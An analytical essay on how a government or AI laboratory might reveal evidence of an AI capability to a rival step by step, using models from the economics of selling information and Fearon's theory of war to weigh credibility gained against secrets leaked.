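# Revealing AI capabilities to a rival in small steps: credibility gained and secrets lost

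## Why a rival is hard to convince without teaching it something

Staged disclosure means revealing evidence of a capability in small pieces, each conditional on how the other side responded to the last. The party revealing the evidence is the discloser, and the rival that sees it is the receiver. With artificial intelligence (AI), the discloser would be a government or a laboratory, and the capability would be something its system can do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The discloser wants the receiver to believe the capability is real, perhaps to deter an attack or to get better terms in a negotiation. Words alone will rarely persuade the receiver. A demonstration might, but a receiver that watches closely may also learn how to copy the system or defend against it.

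The problem is much older than AI. Economists have studied it as a difficulty in selling ideas, and scholars of international relations have encountered it while trying to explain why states go to war.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why information is hard to sell. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, but "then he has in effect acquired it without cost". This problem is called the disclosure paradox. Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot look first might go by the average value of information of that kind. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add that sellers with better than average information then leave the market. The average falls and buyers offer less, until only worthless information is still for sale.

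*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of the paradox. Suppose an inventor has an idea worth 100 with outside investment and 40 without it. She decides how much of the idea to show an investor, who can then pay for what he has seen or use it without paying. At any price above zero, he does better by not paying. The inventor can work this out in advance, so she shows nothing and keeps her 40, and the additional 60 is never created. Economists call this hold-up, where one side benefits from what the other has already given and refuses to give anything in return. The paper's example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude. Once he had shown the design to the authorities, he could hardly threaten to withhold it. Officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he waited some forty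 years for it.

People do sell ideas, in large part because the law protects sellers. A patent lets an inventor show an idea openly, because anyone who uses it needs her permission. Gans, Hsu and Stern (2008), in *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market for Ideas*, found that the rate at which firms struck licensing deals rose significantly once the patent office had allowed the patent. The patent seemed to matter most where the seller had no reputation, broker or copyright to rely on. Under legal protection, showing more can help a sale. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* looks at a 1999 American law that required patent applications to be published 18 months after filing, instead of staying secret until the grant. Biomedical licensing deals then came about ten months sooner on average. Where patents do not apply, firms use confidentiality agreements,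 and Anton and Yao note that courts may find a duty of confidence even when nobody signed one.

None of this protection is complete. Arrow pointed out that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, add that a court may be unable to tell how much know-how passed between two firms, especially if the buyer could plausibly have thought of it independently. But a firm that steals an idea still runs some risk of a lawsuit.

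A rival state runs no comparable risk. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), starts from the standard observation that no authority above states enforces their agreements. Schlegel and Sun illustrate the problem this creates for a sale. An American agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB, the Soviet security service, a list of American spies. The KGB will not pay before checking the names, and has no reason to pay afterwards because the agent can't sue. A state that wants to show a rival its best AI system is in much the same position, except that it is asking for belief, and any concessions that follow, instead of money.

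### Why states want belief and have trouble getting it

A state may want a rival to know its strength because a rival that misjudges it may reject a peaceful settlement. Fearon argues that war destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both agree that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140% (consistent estimates would add up to 100%).

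A strong state that its rival believes is weak can gain by correcting the mistake, and often the rival would gain too. Fearon therefore thinks that to explain a war, it is not enough to point to missing information; one must also explain what stops states from sharing it.

Fearon's explanation is that states have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also hide its strength, if revealing it would leave its forces more vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. These incentives make plain statements nearly useless. If a state could get its rival to demand less merely by announcing that it was strong, weak states would make the same announcement, and the rival, knowing this, would learn nothing from it. In his model, when a state gives up nothing by making an announcement, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the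 risk of war does not change.

In July 1914, for example, Germany discounted a Russian warning before receiving it. On 18 July the German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, and the warning turned out to be true.

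The 1904 war between Japan and Russia is closer to the AI case because the misjudgement was about capability. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. On Fearon's reading, most historians of the war think Japan would have accepted a compromise, and that Russia refused one largely because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. Japan could not correct this belief by talking, because Russia had no reason to trust claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

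I would treat this case with some caution because Fearon is more tentative about concealment than about exaggeration. He called it plausible that the wish to hide capabilities helps cause such disagreements, but said the theory still needed working out.

States can also convince rivals by building weapons, mobilizing troops or stationing forces abroad. These steps are informative if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take them. But some of the most informative steps are also dangerous. Mobilization persuades partly because it makes war more likely, and Fearon even suggests that a rising state may seek out a fight to prove a strength that others doubt. Showing a rival some evidence seems a small sacrifice by comparison, even if it gives away part of a secret.

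AI probably makes these disagreements worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They conclude that two sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Disclosure can help when one side knows things about its system that the other does not. But two governments may also look at the same test results and disagree about what they mean for a war. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning rather than to secrecy, so more disclosure may do little to resolve them.

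Being believed can also be dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if other governments think that the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. Those governments might be tempted to attack first, even if the advantage is not technically possible. A discloser may therefore want rivals to believe that it could defeat an attack, for example, but not that it will soon be able to dictate terms to everyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's framework to AI, gives more weight to states' inability to bind themselves to a bargain than to their hidden information as a cause of war. If that is right, even a perfectly convincing demonstration would leave the larger cause in place.

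### Two missing promises

Anyone who reveals AI capabilities to a rival faces the same two problems Japan faced in 1904. The rival has to allow for a bluff, because it has no guarantee that the discloser is telling the truth. The discloser also risks theft, since the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. Anton and Yao (2005) divide the economics of selling ideas in nearly the same way, into work on how to establish an idea's value and work on the buyer's incentive to steal it.

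A remedy for one of the two promises may do nothing for the other. A state known for honesty can still lose its secret to the first rival it shows, and even a rival that would never copy anything has no particular reason to believe an unfamiliar state's claims. Courts can support both promises among firms by punishing fraud and misuse, but rival states need some other reason to keep each one.

The usual suggestion is repeated dealing, since a party that cheats today loses tomorrow's cooperation. This works less well as the stakes rise. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated meetings don't help because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Patell and Guest make a related point about promises not to abuse an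 AI advantage. The penalty for breaking such a promise has to exceed the gain, and if a party stands to gain dominance over its rivals, the damage to its reputation may not deter it. They are writing about restraint by the stronger side, but I think the argument also applies to a receiver tempted to copy what it has seen. Its promise not to copy may hold if a glimpse is of little use to it, but is not very credible if a single glimpse would let it catch up.

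### Hard evidence, credibility and leakage

The discloser cannot bind itself to tell the truth, so it needs more than assertion, such as hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, describe the standard way to model such evidence. The sender has a hidden trait, called its type, that the other side is trying to learn, and it may send any statement that is true of that type. A laboratory whose system solves 70% of a set of problems could prove "exactly 70%" or "at least 50%", or say nothing, but it could not prove "at least 90%".

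In the classic versions of this model, the receiver reads silence as bad news. The strongest types disclose to stand out from the rest, the best of those who remain then have the same reason to disclose, and this continues until everyone has revealed everything. Ali and colleagues list known obstacles to this unravelling, one of which is that disclosing can harm the discloser. A laboratory with a valuable secret faces this harm, so a rival can't be sure whether a silent laboratory has nothing to show or has something too valuable to reveal.

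Leakage is what the receiver learns, beyond the fact that the claim is true, that helps it copy or counter the capability. If a laboratory tries to prove that its system can find serious flaws in software by handing over one such flaw, the receiver learns something about whether the claim is true. The leakage is the flaw itself, which the receiver can repair or use, and perhaps a hint about where the system looks.

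Credibility is the probability that the receiver gives to the claim being true. A receiver who gives the claim a 1% chance holds odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the discloser shows a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, a laboratory with the system might be able to produce it 80% of the time, and a bluffer 40% of the time, by luck or by hiring very good people. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the receiver should double the odds to 2 to 99, which is still only about 2%. Five more pieces of the same strength raise the probability to roughly 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39%, and a seventh brings the odds to 128 to 99, or about 56%. Seven fairly weak pieces of evidence can therefore lead the receiver to think that a claim it had almost dismissed is more likely true than not.

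The calculation also explains why a bare announcement fails. If a bluffer would be just as likely to make it, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by one, so they don't change.

The result depends heavily on the seven pieces being independent. If a bluffer who could produce the first could produce the other six by the same trick, the whole set is worth a single doubling, and belief stops at 2%. Evidence that the receiver can verify may also do little to support the claim. For example, the receiver can check that a software flaw is real, but a team of people may have found it without any AI. A piece that no bluffer could produce would prove the claim on its own, but I suspect that such pieces are often close to the secret itself, and so are the ones the discloser least wants to hand over.

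Small pieces are attractive partly because each one puts little at risk. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) shows that gradual revelation can ease the hold-up problem when no one can enforce payment. But the leaks add up along with the evidence, and seven harmless-looking fragments may together give a competent rival most of what it needs. In the example, the first piece moves belief by about one percentage point and the seventh by about seventeen, so a discloser that stops early may have given away part of its secret and convinced nobody. Whether small steps serve the discloser depends on whether belief rises faster than the secret leaks.

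## Selling a secret in pieces when no one can enforce payment

The best-known economic theory of staged disclosure covers an easier case than the one rival states face, because the discloser wants money and does not care what the receiver does with the information afterwards. In Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, a firm wants to know whether an agent is competent for a project. The agent can prove her competence, but there are no property rights in the information, so she faces the hold-up problem. Villano (2017) compares her to a consultant who has to win over a client without giving too much away in the pitch.

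When no one can enforce payment, the agent can sell the proof in pieces. She splits it into a series of tests, and the firm pays for each one before she takes it. If the firm misses a payment, she takes no more tests. *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers* (Sadakane, 2023) describes withholding further results in this way as the most effective punishment for a receiver that stops paying. It needs no court, and it works as long as the firm still wants the next result.

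### What the pieces sell for

Suppose the project gains the firm 1 if the agent is competent and loses it 1 if she is not. The firm thinks the two are equally likely, so its expected profit is zero. Once it knows she is competent, it can go ahead with the project and keep the whole gain.

If the agent offers one decisive test, the firm expects a 50% chance of learning that she is competent and gaining 1. Otherwise it drops the project and loses nothing. The test is therefore worth 0.5 to the firm, which is the most it will pay. An incompetent agent can collect the same 0.5 before failing.

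Now suppose she offers two tests. A competent agent always passes the first, and an incompetent one passes it a third of the time. The firm therefore expects a pass with probability two-thirds, and a pass raises its belief that she is competent to 75%. At that belief the project is worth 0.5 to the firm (a 75% chance of gaining 1, less a 25% chance of losing 1). Since the firm has a two-thirds chance of reaching that point, she can charge 0.33 for the first test. The second test shows for certain whether she is competent, which raises the value of the firm's position from 0.5 to 0.75, so she can sell it for 0.25. A competent agent passes both and collects about 0.58, more than she could get for the single test.

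The same calculation works for steps of any size. If a test would raise the firm's belief from p to a higher level q, the firm expects a pass with probability p/q. The project is worth 2p − 1 to the firm before the test and 2q − 1 after a pass. The price is the expected value after the test minus the value before it:

(p/q)(2q − 1) − (2p − 1) = 1 − p/q

The price of a very small step is roughly the proportional rise in belief, so a step from 50% to 51% sells for about 0.02. As the steps get smaller, the total payment for raising belief from 50% to certainty approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Ten well-chosen tests are enough to bring in 0.67.

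Splitting the test doesn't change the total the firm expects to pay, which is still 0.5, the value of the information to it. But an incompetent agent tends to fail one of the tests and miss the later payments, so more of the money goes to the competent one. With very many small tests, a competent agent gets 0.69 and an incompetent one gets 0.31 on average. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) point out in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* that an agent in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model who did not yet know whether she was competent would have no reason to prefer many tests to one. They add that in some of the model's equilibria the agent sells everything in the first period. So the theory shows that gradual sale can work and that a capable seller has reason to want it, but not that buyers and sellers will settle on it.

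Small steps appeal to a laboratory with a real capability because they separate it from bluffers while the payments are still coming in. The receiver benefits less, since it still pays bluffers something and its total bill is the same.

### Why the first piece is free

In the example, the firm started out giving the agent a 50% chance of being competent, which is exactly where it becomes willing to invest. If it instead started at 10%, it wouldn't pay for a test that could raise this to 50% at most, because the result would not change what it does. The agent could sell a single decisive test, but only for 0.1.

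She does better by giving some of the proof away. Suppose she takes a free test that a competent agent always passes and an incompetent one passes one time in nine. If she passes, the firm's belief that she is competent rises to one half, and she can sell the rest of the proof for 0.5 in one piece or up to 0.69 in many. A competent agent knows she will pass, so she expects to gain from taking the free test. She should give away no more than this, because above one half the firm will pay for every further step. Hörner and Skrzypacz likewise find that it can be optimal to give away part of the information first and sell the rest in "dribs and drabs".

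This is discouraging for a discloser that starts with very little credibility. If the receiver initially gives its claim a 1% chance of being true, six pieces of evidence that each double the odds still leave that chance below 50%. A receiver that would change its behaviour only above 50% would pay nothing for any of the six. In the model this doesn't matter much, since the agent loses nothing by taking a free test. But a laboratory whose evidence leaks secrets would have given up the secrets in all six pieces before it could ask for anything in return.

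### What a trusted third party adds

An agent who sells her information in pieces can capture only part of its value. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that a third party lets her capture the maximum. An escrow arrangement is probably the easiest way to see why. In the earlier example, the firm that starts at one half deposits 1 with someone both sides trust, who examines the agent's evidence in private. If she is competent, the third party tells the firm and gives her the money. Otherwise the firm gets its deposit back. The firm breaks even in both cases, so a price just below 1 would make it willing to take part.

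| How the agent sells her proof | Competent agent receives | Incompetent agent receives, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two tests, with belief rising to 75% and then 100% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ten well-chosen tests | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Very many small tests | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| A third party holds the money | 1.00 | 0 |

A third party can make payment depend on the test result, which the firm and the agent cannot do by themselves. Without one, a firm that pays before the test also pays incompetent agents, and a firm that has already seen the result has no reason to pay. Splitting the test into parts partly substitutes for the third party, because each payment after the first depends on the results so far.

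A mediator between two AI powers could also tell the receiver whether a claim is true without revealing the evidence. The receiver would become more confident in the claim while learning very little of the secret. But the mediator would have to understand the evidence, report on it honestly and keep it secret from everyone, and both governments would have to trust it to do so. Technical methods may be able to do part of this job without a mediator.

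### Tests the receiver can see

A gradual sale also depends on what the firm can observe. Sadakane notes that in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, the firm must see which test the agent is taking and verify the result, and that talk alone does not help. In the example, a pass moved the firm's belief from 50% to 75% only because the firm knew that incompetent agents pass a third of the time. If the agent could take twenty tests in private and show the firm only one that she passed, a pass would raise the firm's belief much less.

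Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026), in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, study a market where this kind of selection is possible. A landowner can buy reports from an engineer on whether her land is stable enough to build on. She can show them to buyers or hide them, and the buyers can't see which reports she bought. The land has a 75% chance of being stable, and it is worth 1 if stable and nothing otherwise. With a single report, the engineer can be sure of earning only about 3/16. But if either having no sinkholes or having compact enough soil makes the land stable, the engineer can sell a separate report on each and be sure of earning about 1/4.

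The advantage disappears if the land has to pass on both counts. Buyers who see one good report may then suspect that the owner is hiding a bad one. Many claims about AI also seem to depend on several things all being true. If a laboratory says that its system can carry out a whole cyberattack, the system has to be able to find a way in, avoid detection and do damage once inside. A rival that sees evidence of only the first ability may reasonably wonder about the others. The laboratory would do better to agree with the rival in advance on which tests it will run, and to show every result.

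### When the receiver may be a betrayer

So far the uncertainty has been about the discloser, but in Xu (2021), *A model of gradual information disclosure*, it is about the recipient. A financial expert has valuable private information, which she can either use herself or disclose to an investor. She doesn't know whether the investor is aligned and will always cooperate, or is biased and may betray her when it suits him. Xu finds that the expert can reduce the hold-up problem by disclosing gradually, and that the amount she discloses and what she learns about the investor develop together.

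Suppose the expert thinks there is a 40% chance that the investor is aligned, and that a biased investor would betray her over a small first piece half the time. If he cooperates, she should raise her estimate to 57%. If he cooperates again in a second round with the same odds of betrayal, it rises to 73%. She can now risk a larger piece, though a larger piece also gives a biased investor more reason to betray her.

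Biased investors can't all behave the same way at the start. If they always cooperated over small pieces, the expert would learn nothing from it and have no reason to disclose larger ones. If they always betrayed her at once, she could conclude from a single act of cooperation that an investor was aligned. She would then disclose everything, so a biased investor would do better to wait and betray her after that. One would therefore expect some biased investors to betray her early and others to cooperate until she discloses more. Small steps limit the expert's loss from an early betrayal, but they can't rule out a later, more damaging one.

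The expert can do better still by committing to a deadline or a schedule of disclosure. Without a commitment, she would presumably decide on each piece according to how much she trusted the investor at that point. A schedule could promise larger pieces later than she would otherwise choose, so the investor would lose more by betraying her early. A deadline could limit how long he can keep her waiting, because she can always stop and use the information herself. A government might make such a commitment by publishing a timetable of demonstrations. It would be promising only its own conduct, which is easier than getting a rival to promise not to copy, but it would also find it harder to stop if something went wrong.

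The process depends on the expert being able to tell when the investor has betrayed her. If a rival state copies a training technique in its own laboratories, the discloser may not find out for years, if ever. Until then, the discloser can't tell a betrayer from an honest partner, so its trust should hardly change. Small steps therefore seem better suited to information whose misuse is quickly visible. For example, if a laboratory reveals a flaw in widely used software and attacks exploiting it begin the following week, the laboratory has some evidence about whether the receiver can be trusted.

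### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez study a seller who has no private information. If the seller and the buyer start with the same beliefs, no sequence of smaller sales earns more on average than selling everything at once for what it is worth to the buyer. If they start with different beliefs, and each knows that the other disagrees, the seller always expects to earn more by selling in stages.

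In one example, a manager is 90% sure that he knows whether his firm's data is safe. A correct decision about updating the firewall is worth 1 to him and a wrong one is worth nothing, so he would pay at most 0.1 for a decisive test. The seller thinks there is only a 50% chance that the manager is right. She starts with a free test that confirms his view eight times in nine if he is right, and never if he is wrong. If the test doesn't confirm his view, his confidence drops to 50%, and he will now pay 0.5 for a decisive test. The manager thinks there is only a 20% chance of this happening, so he expects to pay 0.1 on average, the same as before. The seller thinks the chance is five in nine, so she expects to earn about 0.28.

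The free test is useful here for much the same reason as it was for the competent agent. Both sellers assign a higher probability than the buyer does to a result that makes the buyer want more information. Each additional round raises the seller's expected revenue by less, and in this example the total stays below the 0.5 she could expect if she could charge the manager only when he turned out to be wrong. Impatience, costly tests and a dislike of risk would each push her towards selling the information in fewer, larger pieces.

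Selling information in stages can also earn a seller more when the buyer is the one with private information. In *Sequential Information Selling*, Förster and Närmann (2025) find that in medical testing, a free test followed by a conclusive one is often enough to earn more than a one-off sale.

Rival governments often disagree about what an AI system can do, but Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's model of different beliefs covers only some of these disagreements. It assumes that the two sides agree on how likely each test result is if the claim is true and if it is false, and disagree only about how likely the claim was before any tests. If a laboratory thinks a benchmark score shows real hacking ability, while its rival thinks the system probably saw the answers in training, they disagree about how likely that score would be if the claim were false, and the model doesn't apply. The analysis also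 gives a receiver some reason to be wary of free samples. A regulator whose beliefs lay between the two sides' would expect the buyer to pay too much, and could protect him by banning free samples.

### What goes wrong between rival states

In the worked example, the firm pays 0.02 in money for a step worth 0.02. The first difficulty for states is that they more often pay each other in concessions, such as withdrawing troops or lifting export controls, which are hard to divide into small amounts. If even the smallest concession a receiver can make is worth more to it than the next piece of evidence, the receiver will refuse. The discloser then has to offer a larger piece, which puts more at risk, or ask for something easier to divide, such as a disclosure in return.

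A more serious difficulty is that the receiver may gain at the discloser's expense. In *Selling Information to a Competitor*, Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of a firm selling information to a rival. Suppose a piece of information makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to take the right action, and this is worth 10 to the rival. If the seller loses 6 from this, any price between 6 and 10 leaves both better off. If the seller loses 10 or more, it does best to sell nothing. Their model covers a single purchase, but the seller's loss is proportional to the rival's gain, so splitting the information into smaller pieces would not help, because each piece would carry its share of the loss. In a contest where whatever one state gains the other loses, no price would leave both better off.

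Harm to the discloser also causes a problem at the end of the sequence. In the worked example, the agent is paid for the last test before she takes it, and she has nothing to lose by taking it. If the test gave away a valuable secret, she would be tempted to keep the money and skip the test. The firm would foresee this and refuse to pay for the last test. The test before it would then in effect be the last, so the firm would not pay for that one either, and so on back to the first.

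Sadakane studies a sale in which the receiver pays after each message. The seller has to hold back some information, which Sadakane calls "the last hostage", until after the final payment. He still hands it over then, because he cares about the receiver's decision as well as the money. Even unverifiable messages can carry information in this model if the receiver pays more for less flattering ones, which makes exaggeration less tempting, but states are unlikely to reward a rival for admitting weakness.

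A state that wants its rival to believe its claims has some reason to finish the tests it started, since refusing the last one would look like an admission of bluffing. The comparison with a sale is most misleading here. The agent's evidence is valuable to the firm because it shows whether she is competent, so she is selling belief. A strong state that wants to avoid a war may be glad to convince its rival for nothing. It would want payment for the secrets it leaks in the process, and would hardly need any if it could find convincing evidence that leaked very little.

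## When small steps build belief faster than they leak

The closest formal account of when evidence persuades faster than it leaks secrets is *Achieving Cooperation Under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2013), a working paper that became a 2015 journal article. In its model, which doesn't include money, two parties are considering a joint project, such as two laboratories that might build a shared system to defend computer networks. Each can prove its ability only by showing know-how that the other could exploit if the project fell through.

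Each party is either genuine or a bluffer. Its evidence is like a long recipe, which it can show in pieces of any size but only in a fixed order. A genuine party's recipe is complete, while a bluffer's has a fatal flaw somewhere that the other side will recognize once it is shown. The parties take turns showing pieces, and the project succeeds only if both are genuine and both show everything.

When a party has shown a share N of its evidence, F(N) is the chance that a bluffer's flaw has come to light, and h(N) is the harm a genuine party suffers from having shown that much, on a scale where the harm from showing everything is 1. F measures how much the evidence proves, and h measures leakage by the damage it does rather than by the bits of information that get out.

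Suppose the receiver initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the discloser is genuine, and a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in a bluffer's evidence, so that F(N) = N. After seeing half the evidence without a flaw, the receiver has ruled out half the bluffers, and by Bayes' rule its belief rises to 67%. The harm done by then depends on the kind of secret. A secret with h(N) = N³ is of little use until it is nearly complete, while one with h(N) = √N does much of its harm early, perhaps because the hard part was knowing which approach works.

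| Evidence shown | Belief that the discloser is genuine | Harm if h(N) = N³ | Harm if h(N) = √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 57% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

### The leakage sum

Two genuine parties end up showing each other everything, whatever the schedule. The schedule matters only when a genuine party meets a bluffer, because the genuine party stops as soon as it sees the bluffer's flaw. A good schedule reveals that flaw before the genuine party has shown much.

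Let N₁ be the share that the first party has shown after round 1, N₂ the share that the second party has shown after round 2, N₃ the first party's new total after round 3, and so on for T rounds. Suppose a bluffer speaks in round t + 1. It had shown Nₜ₋₁ the last time it spoke, so the chance that its flaw appears in this round is F(Nₜ₊₁) − F(Nₜ₋₁). By then the genuine party has shown Nₜ and suffered harm h(Nₜ). Multiplying the two and adding up the rounds gives the total leakage:

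L = Σ [F(Nₜ₊₁) − F(Nₜ₋₁)] × h(Nₜ), for t = 1 to T − 1, with N₀ = 0

The total combines what each party can expect to lose if it is genuine and the other is a bluffer.

If the first party shows everything at once, it loses 1 if the second party is bluffing. The second party sees all this before showing anything, so it loses nothing, and L = 1.

Now add one pause. The first party shows a share x, the second shows everything, and the first then shows the rest. A genuine first party loses only h(x) to a bluffer, whose flaw must appear in round 2. But a genuine second party now shows everything to a first party that may still be bluffing, and it loses 1 if the flaw lies beyond x, which has probability 1 − F(x). The total is:

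L = h(x) + 1 − F(x) = 1 − [F(x) − h(x)]

The pause therefore reduces leakage if F(x) is greater than h(x), meaning that the evidence shown before the pause has exposed a larger share of the bluffers than the share of the total harm it has caused.

### Three cases

If F and h are equal at every point, every schedule leaks exactly 1. Each term in the sum becomes h(Nₜ₊₁)h(Nₜ) − h(Nₜ)h(Nₜ₋₁), and its second product cancels the first product of the term before. Only the last product remains, which is 1 × 1.

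If h is greater than F throughout, proof comes late relative to harm, and one party should show everything first. By the same cancellation, replacing each h in the sum with the smaller F would bring the total to exactly 1, so the true total for any schedule with a pause is more than 1.

In the third case, F is greater than h somewhere, and at least one schedule with a pause beats full disclosure. If F is also strictly concave when plotted against h, each additional unit of harm rules out fewer bluffers than the last, and Dziuda and Gradwohl show that adding another round can always reduce leakage further. The party that has shown less is earlier on the curve, where a unit of harm rules out more bluffers, so it should go next, and the two parties should keep the amounts they have shown as close to equal as possible.

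With F(N) = N and h(N) = N³, the best place for a single pause is at 58% of the evidence. By then the first party's evidence has unmasked 58% of bluffers and done 19% of the harm, so total leakage falls from 1 to about 0.62. More rounds reduce it further:

| Schedule | First party's expected loss to a bluffer | Second party's expected loss to a bluffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party shows everything at once | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
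| Best three rounds | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Best four rounds | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Very many small steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row is easy to check. With tiny steps the two parties are always almost level, so a genuine party loses the value of h at the point where the other's flaw appears. The average of N³ over all the places where the flaw could be is 1/4, so the total for two parties is 1/2. Dziuda and Gradwohl give the general formula 2/(α + 1) for h = F^α with α > 1, and here α is 3.

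With h(N) = √N, the average harm when the flaw appears is 2/3, so very small steps leak about 1.33 in total, a third more than full disclosure. Even a single pause raises the total. Pausing after a quarter of the evidence raises it to 1.25, because half the harm has been done by then but only a quarter of the bluffers have been exposed. For any secret, very small steps beat full disclosure only if the average harm when a bluffer's flaw appears is less than half the harm of full disclosure.

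In the first example, most of the benefit comes from the first pause, which saves 0.38. A fourth round saves another 0.07, and all later rounds together save only 0.05. If each extra round meant a loss of 0.1, in delay or in officials' time, three rounds would be best. Dziuda and Gradwohl also conclude that the best number of rounds is finite when each round brings a loss.

The savings are also unevenly shared. In the model, the best schedule minimizes the two parties' combined losses, but the second party loses 0.25 if both proceed in small steps and nothing if the first shows everything at once. The second party therefore has a reason to object to small steps once the order is settled. Before then, the two rivals could agree on small steps, since each would expect to lose 0.25 that way and 0.5 under full disclosure.

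### Would the parties keep to the schedule?

Dziuda and Gradwohl find that the parties can keep to almost any disclosure schedule if each treats a departure from it as a sign of bluffing. A party that shows less than expected then gets nothing more from a genuine partner. This is guaranteed to work if the project's value to a genuine party, multiplied by the initial chance that the other is genuine, is greater than the harm from showing everything. If each gives the other a 10% chance of being genuine, the project must be worth more than ten times that harm to meet this condition.

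The parties may also show nothing at all, but in this model they can't exchange some of their evidence and never reach the project. The last party to disclose in such an exchange would get nothing for it, so the exchange would unravel from the end, as a sale does when the last test gives away a valuable secret. The project prevents this by giving that party something to gain by finishing.

### Which evidence to show first

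If the parties can choose the order, Dziuda and Gradwohl advise starting with the evidence that only a genuine party is likely to have and that does least harm if it leaks. The order can matter more than the number of pieces. Suppose each party has two pieces of evidence. Piece A would unmask 60% of bluffers and does 0.2 of the harm, while piece B would unmask the other 40% and does the remaining 0.8. If the first party shows A and then pauses while the second shows everything, total leakage is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it starts with B, the total is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Full disclosure would leak 1, so pausing reduces leakage by 0.4 if A comes first but increases it by 0.4 if B does.

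With more pieces, the sender would rank them by how many bluffers each rules out per unit of harm, and show the highest-ranked first. Weak evidence can come early if it gives away almost nothing. The rule is harder to apply when pieces are harmful only in combination, like two halves of a password, because the harm from each then depends on what the receiver already has.

Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed (2018), in *To reveal or not to reveal*, reach a different conclusion about proof. In their model, two agents want to find out whether they are the same type while revealing as little as possible if they are not. They reveal their traits one at a time, in an order that depends on how sensitive each trait is (presumably with the least sensitive first). The rarity of a trait does not affect the order. Revealing a rare trait tells the partner more straight away, but it also screens out more partners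 before they can learn about the other traits, and the two effects cancel out.

The two models define harm differently. In Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed's model, agents suffer more harm the more accurately a partner can guess their type, so stronger evidence is more harmful. Dziuda and Gradwohl treat harm as a separate quantity, which can be small even when the proof is strong. Their model better fits a laboratory that is happy for a rival to know what its system can do but wants to keep the method secret. Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed's is closer to the position of a state that fears attack if others learn how far ahead it is. Being believed is part of the harm to that state, so no order of disclosures can make it credible without harming it.

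Dziuda and Gradwohl also note that in Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed's setting, one agent reveals and the other only confirms or denies a match. Going step by step always helps there, because the first agent can stop at the first mismatch. When both sides have something to prove, small steps can do harm, because each pause that protects one side exposes the other.

### Growing and shrinking steps

When the number of rounds is limited, the size of the steps matters too. In the best four-round schedule above, the first party starts with 42% of its evidence, the second answers with 73%, and then both show everything. The harm at each stage is 0.07, 0.39 and 1, so the steps, measured by the increase in harm, grow from 0.07 to 0.31 to 0.61.

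Steps should grow in this way if the proof gained per unit of harm falls steeply at first and then levels off. Early on, a party that gets far ahead gives up much more for each bluffer it unmasks than its partner would, so the two should stay close together. Later it matters less who goes next, so they can take bigger steps. If the proof gained per unit of harm falls at a steady rate, the steps should be equal, and if it falls slowly at first and faster later, they should shrink. For example, if F equals (4h − h³)/3, the best single pause comes when 58% of the harm is done, leaving a smaller step of 42%.

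Dziuda and Gradwohl's 2013 paper states the reverse of this rule. The mistake seems to be in the last step of the proof, which compares the curve's slope at two points as if the slope were rising, when in this case it is falling. Both worked examples fit the corrected rule.

### When a bad partner can wait

Economists have other reasons to recommend starting small. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and its sequel, *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002), model two partners who jointly decide how much is at stake in their relationship and individually decide whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is a good type. The partners generally do best to begin with low stakes and raise them over time, and good types can then reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. Stakes can rise faster when both partners are uncertain than when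 only one is.

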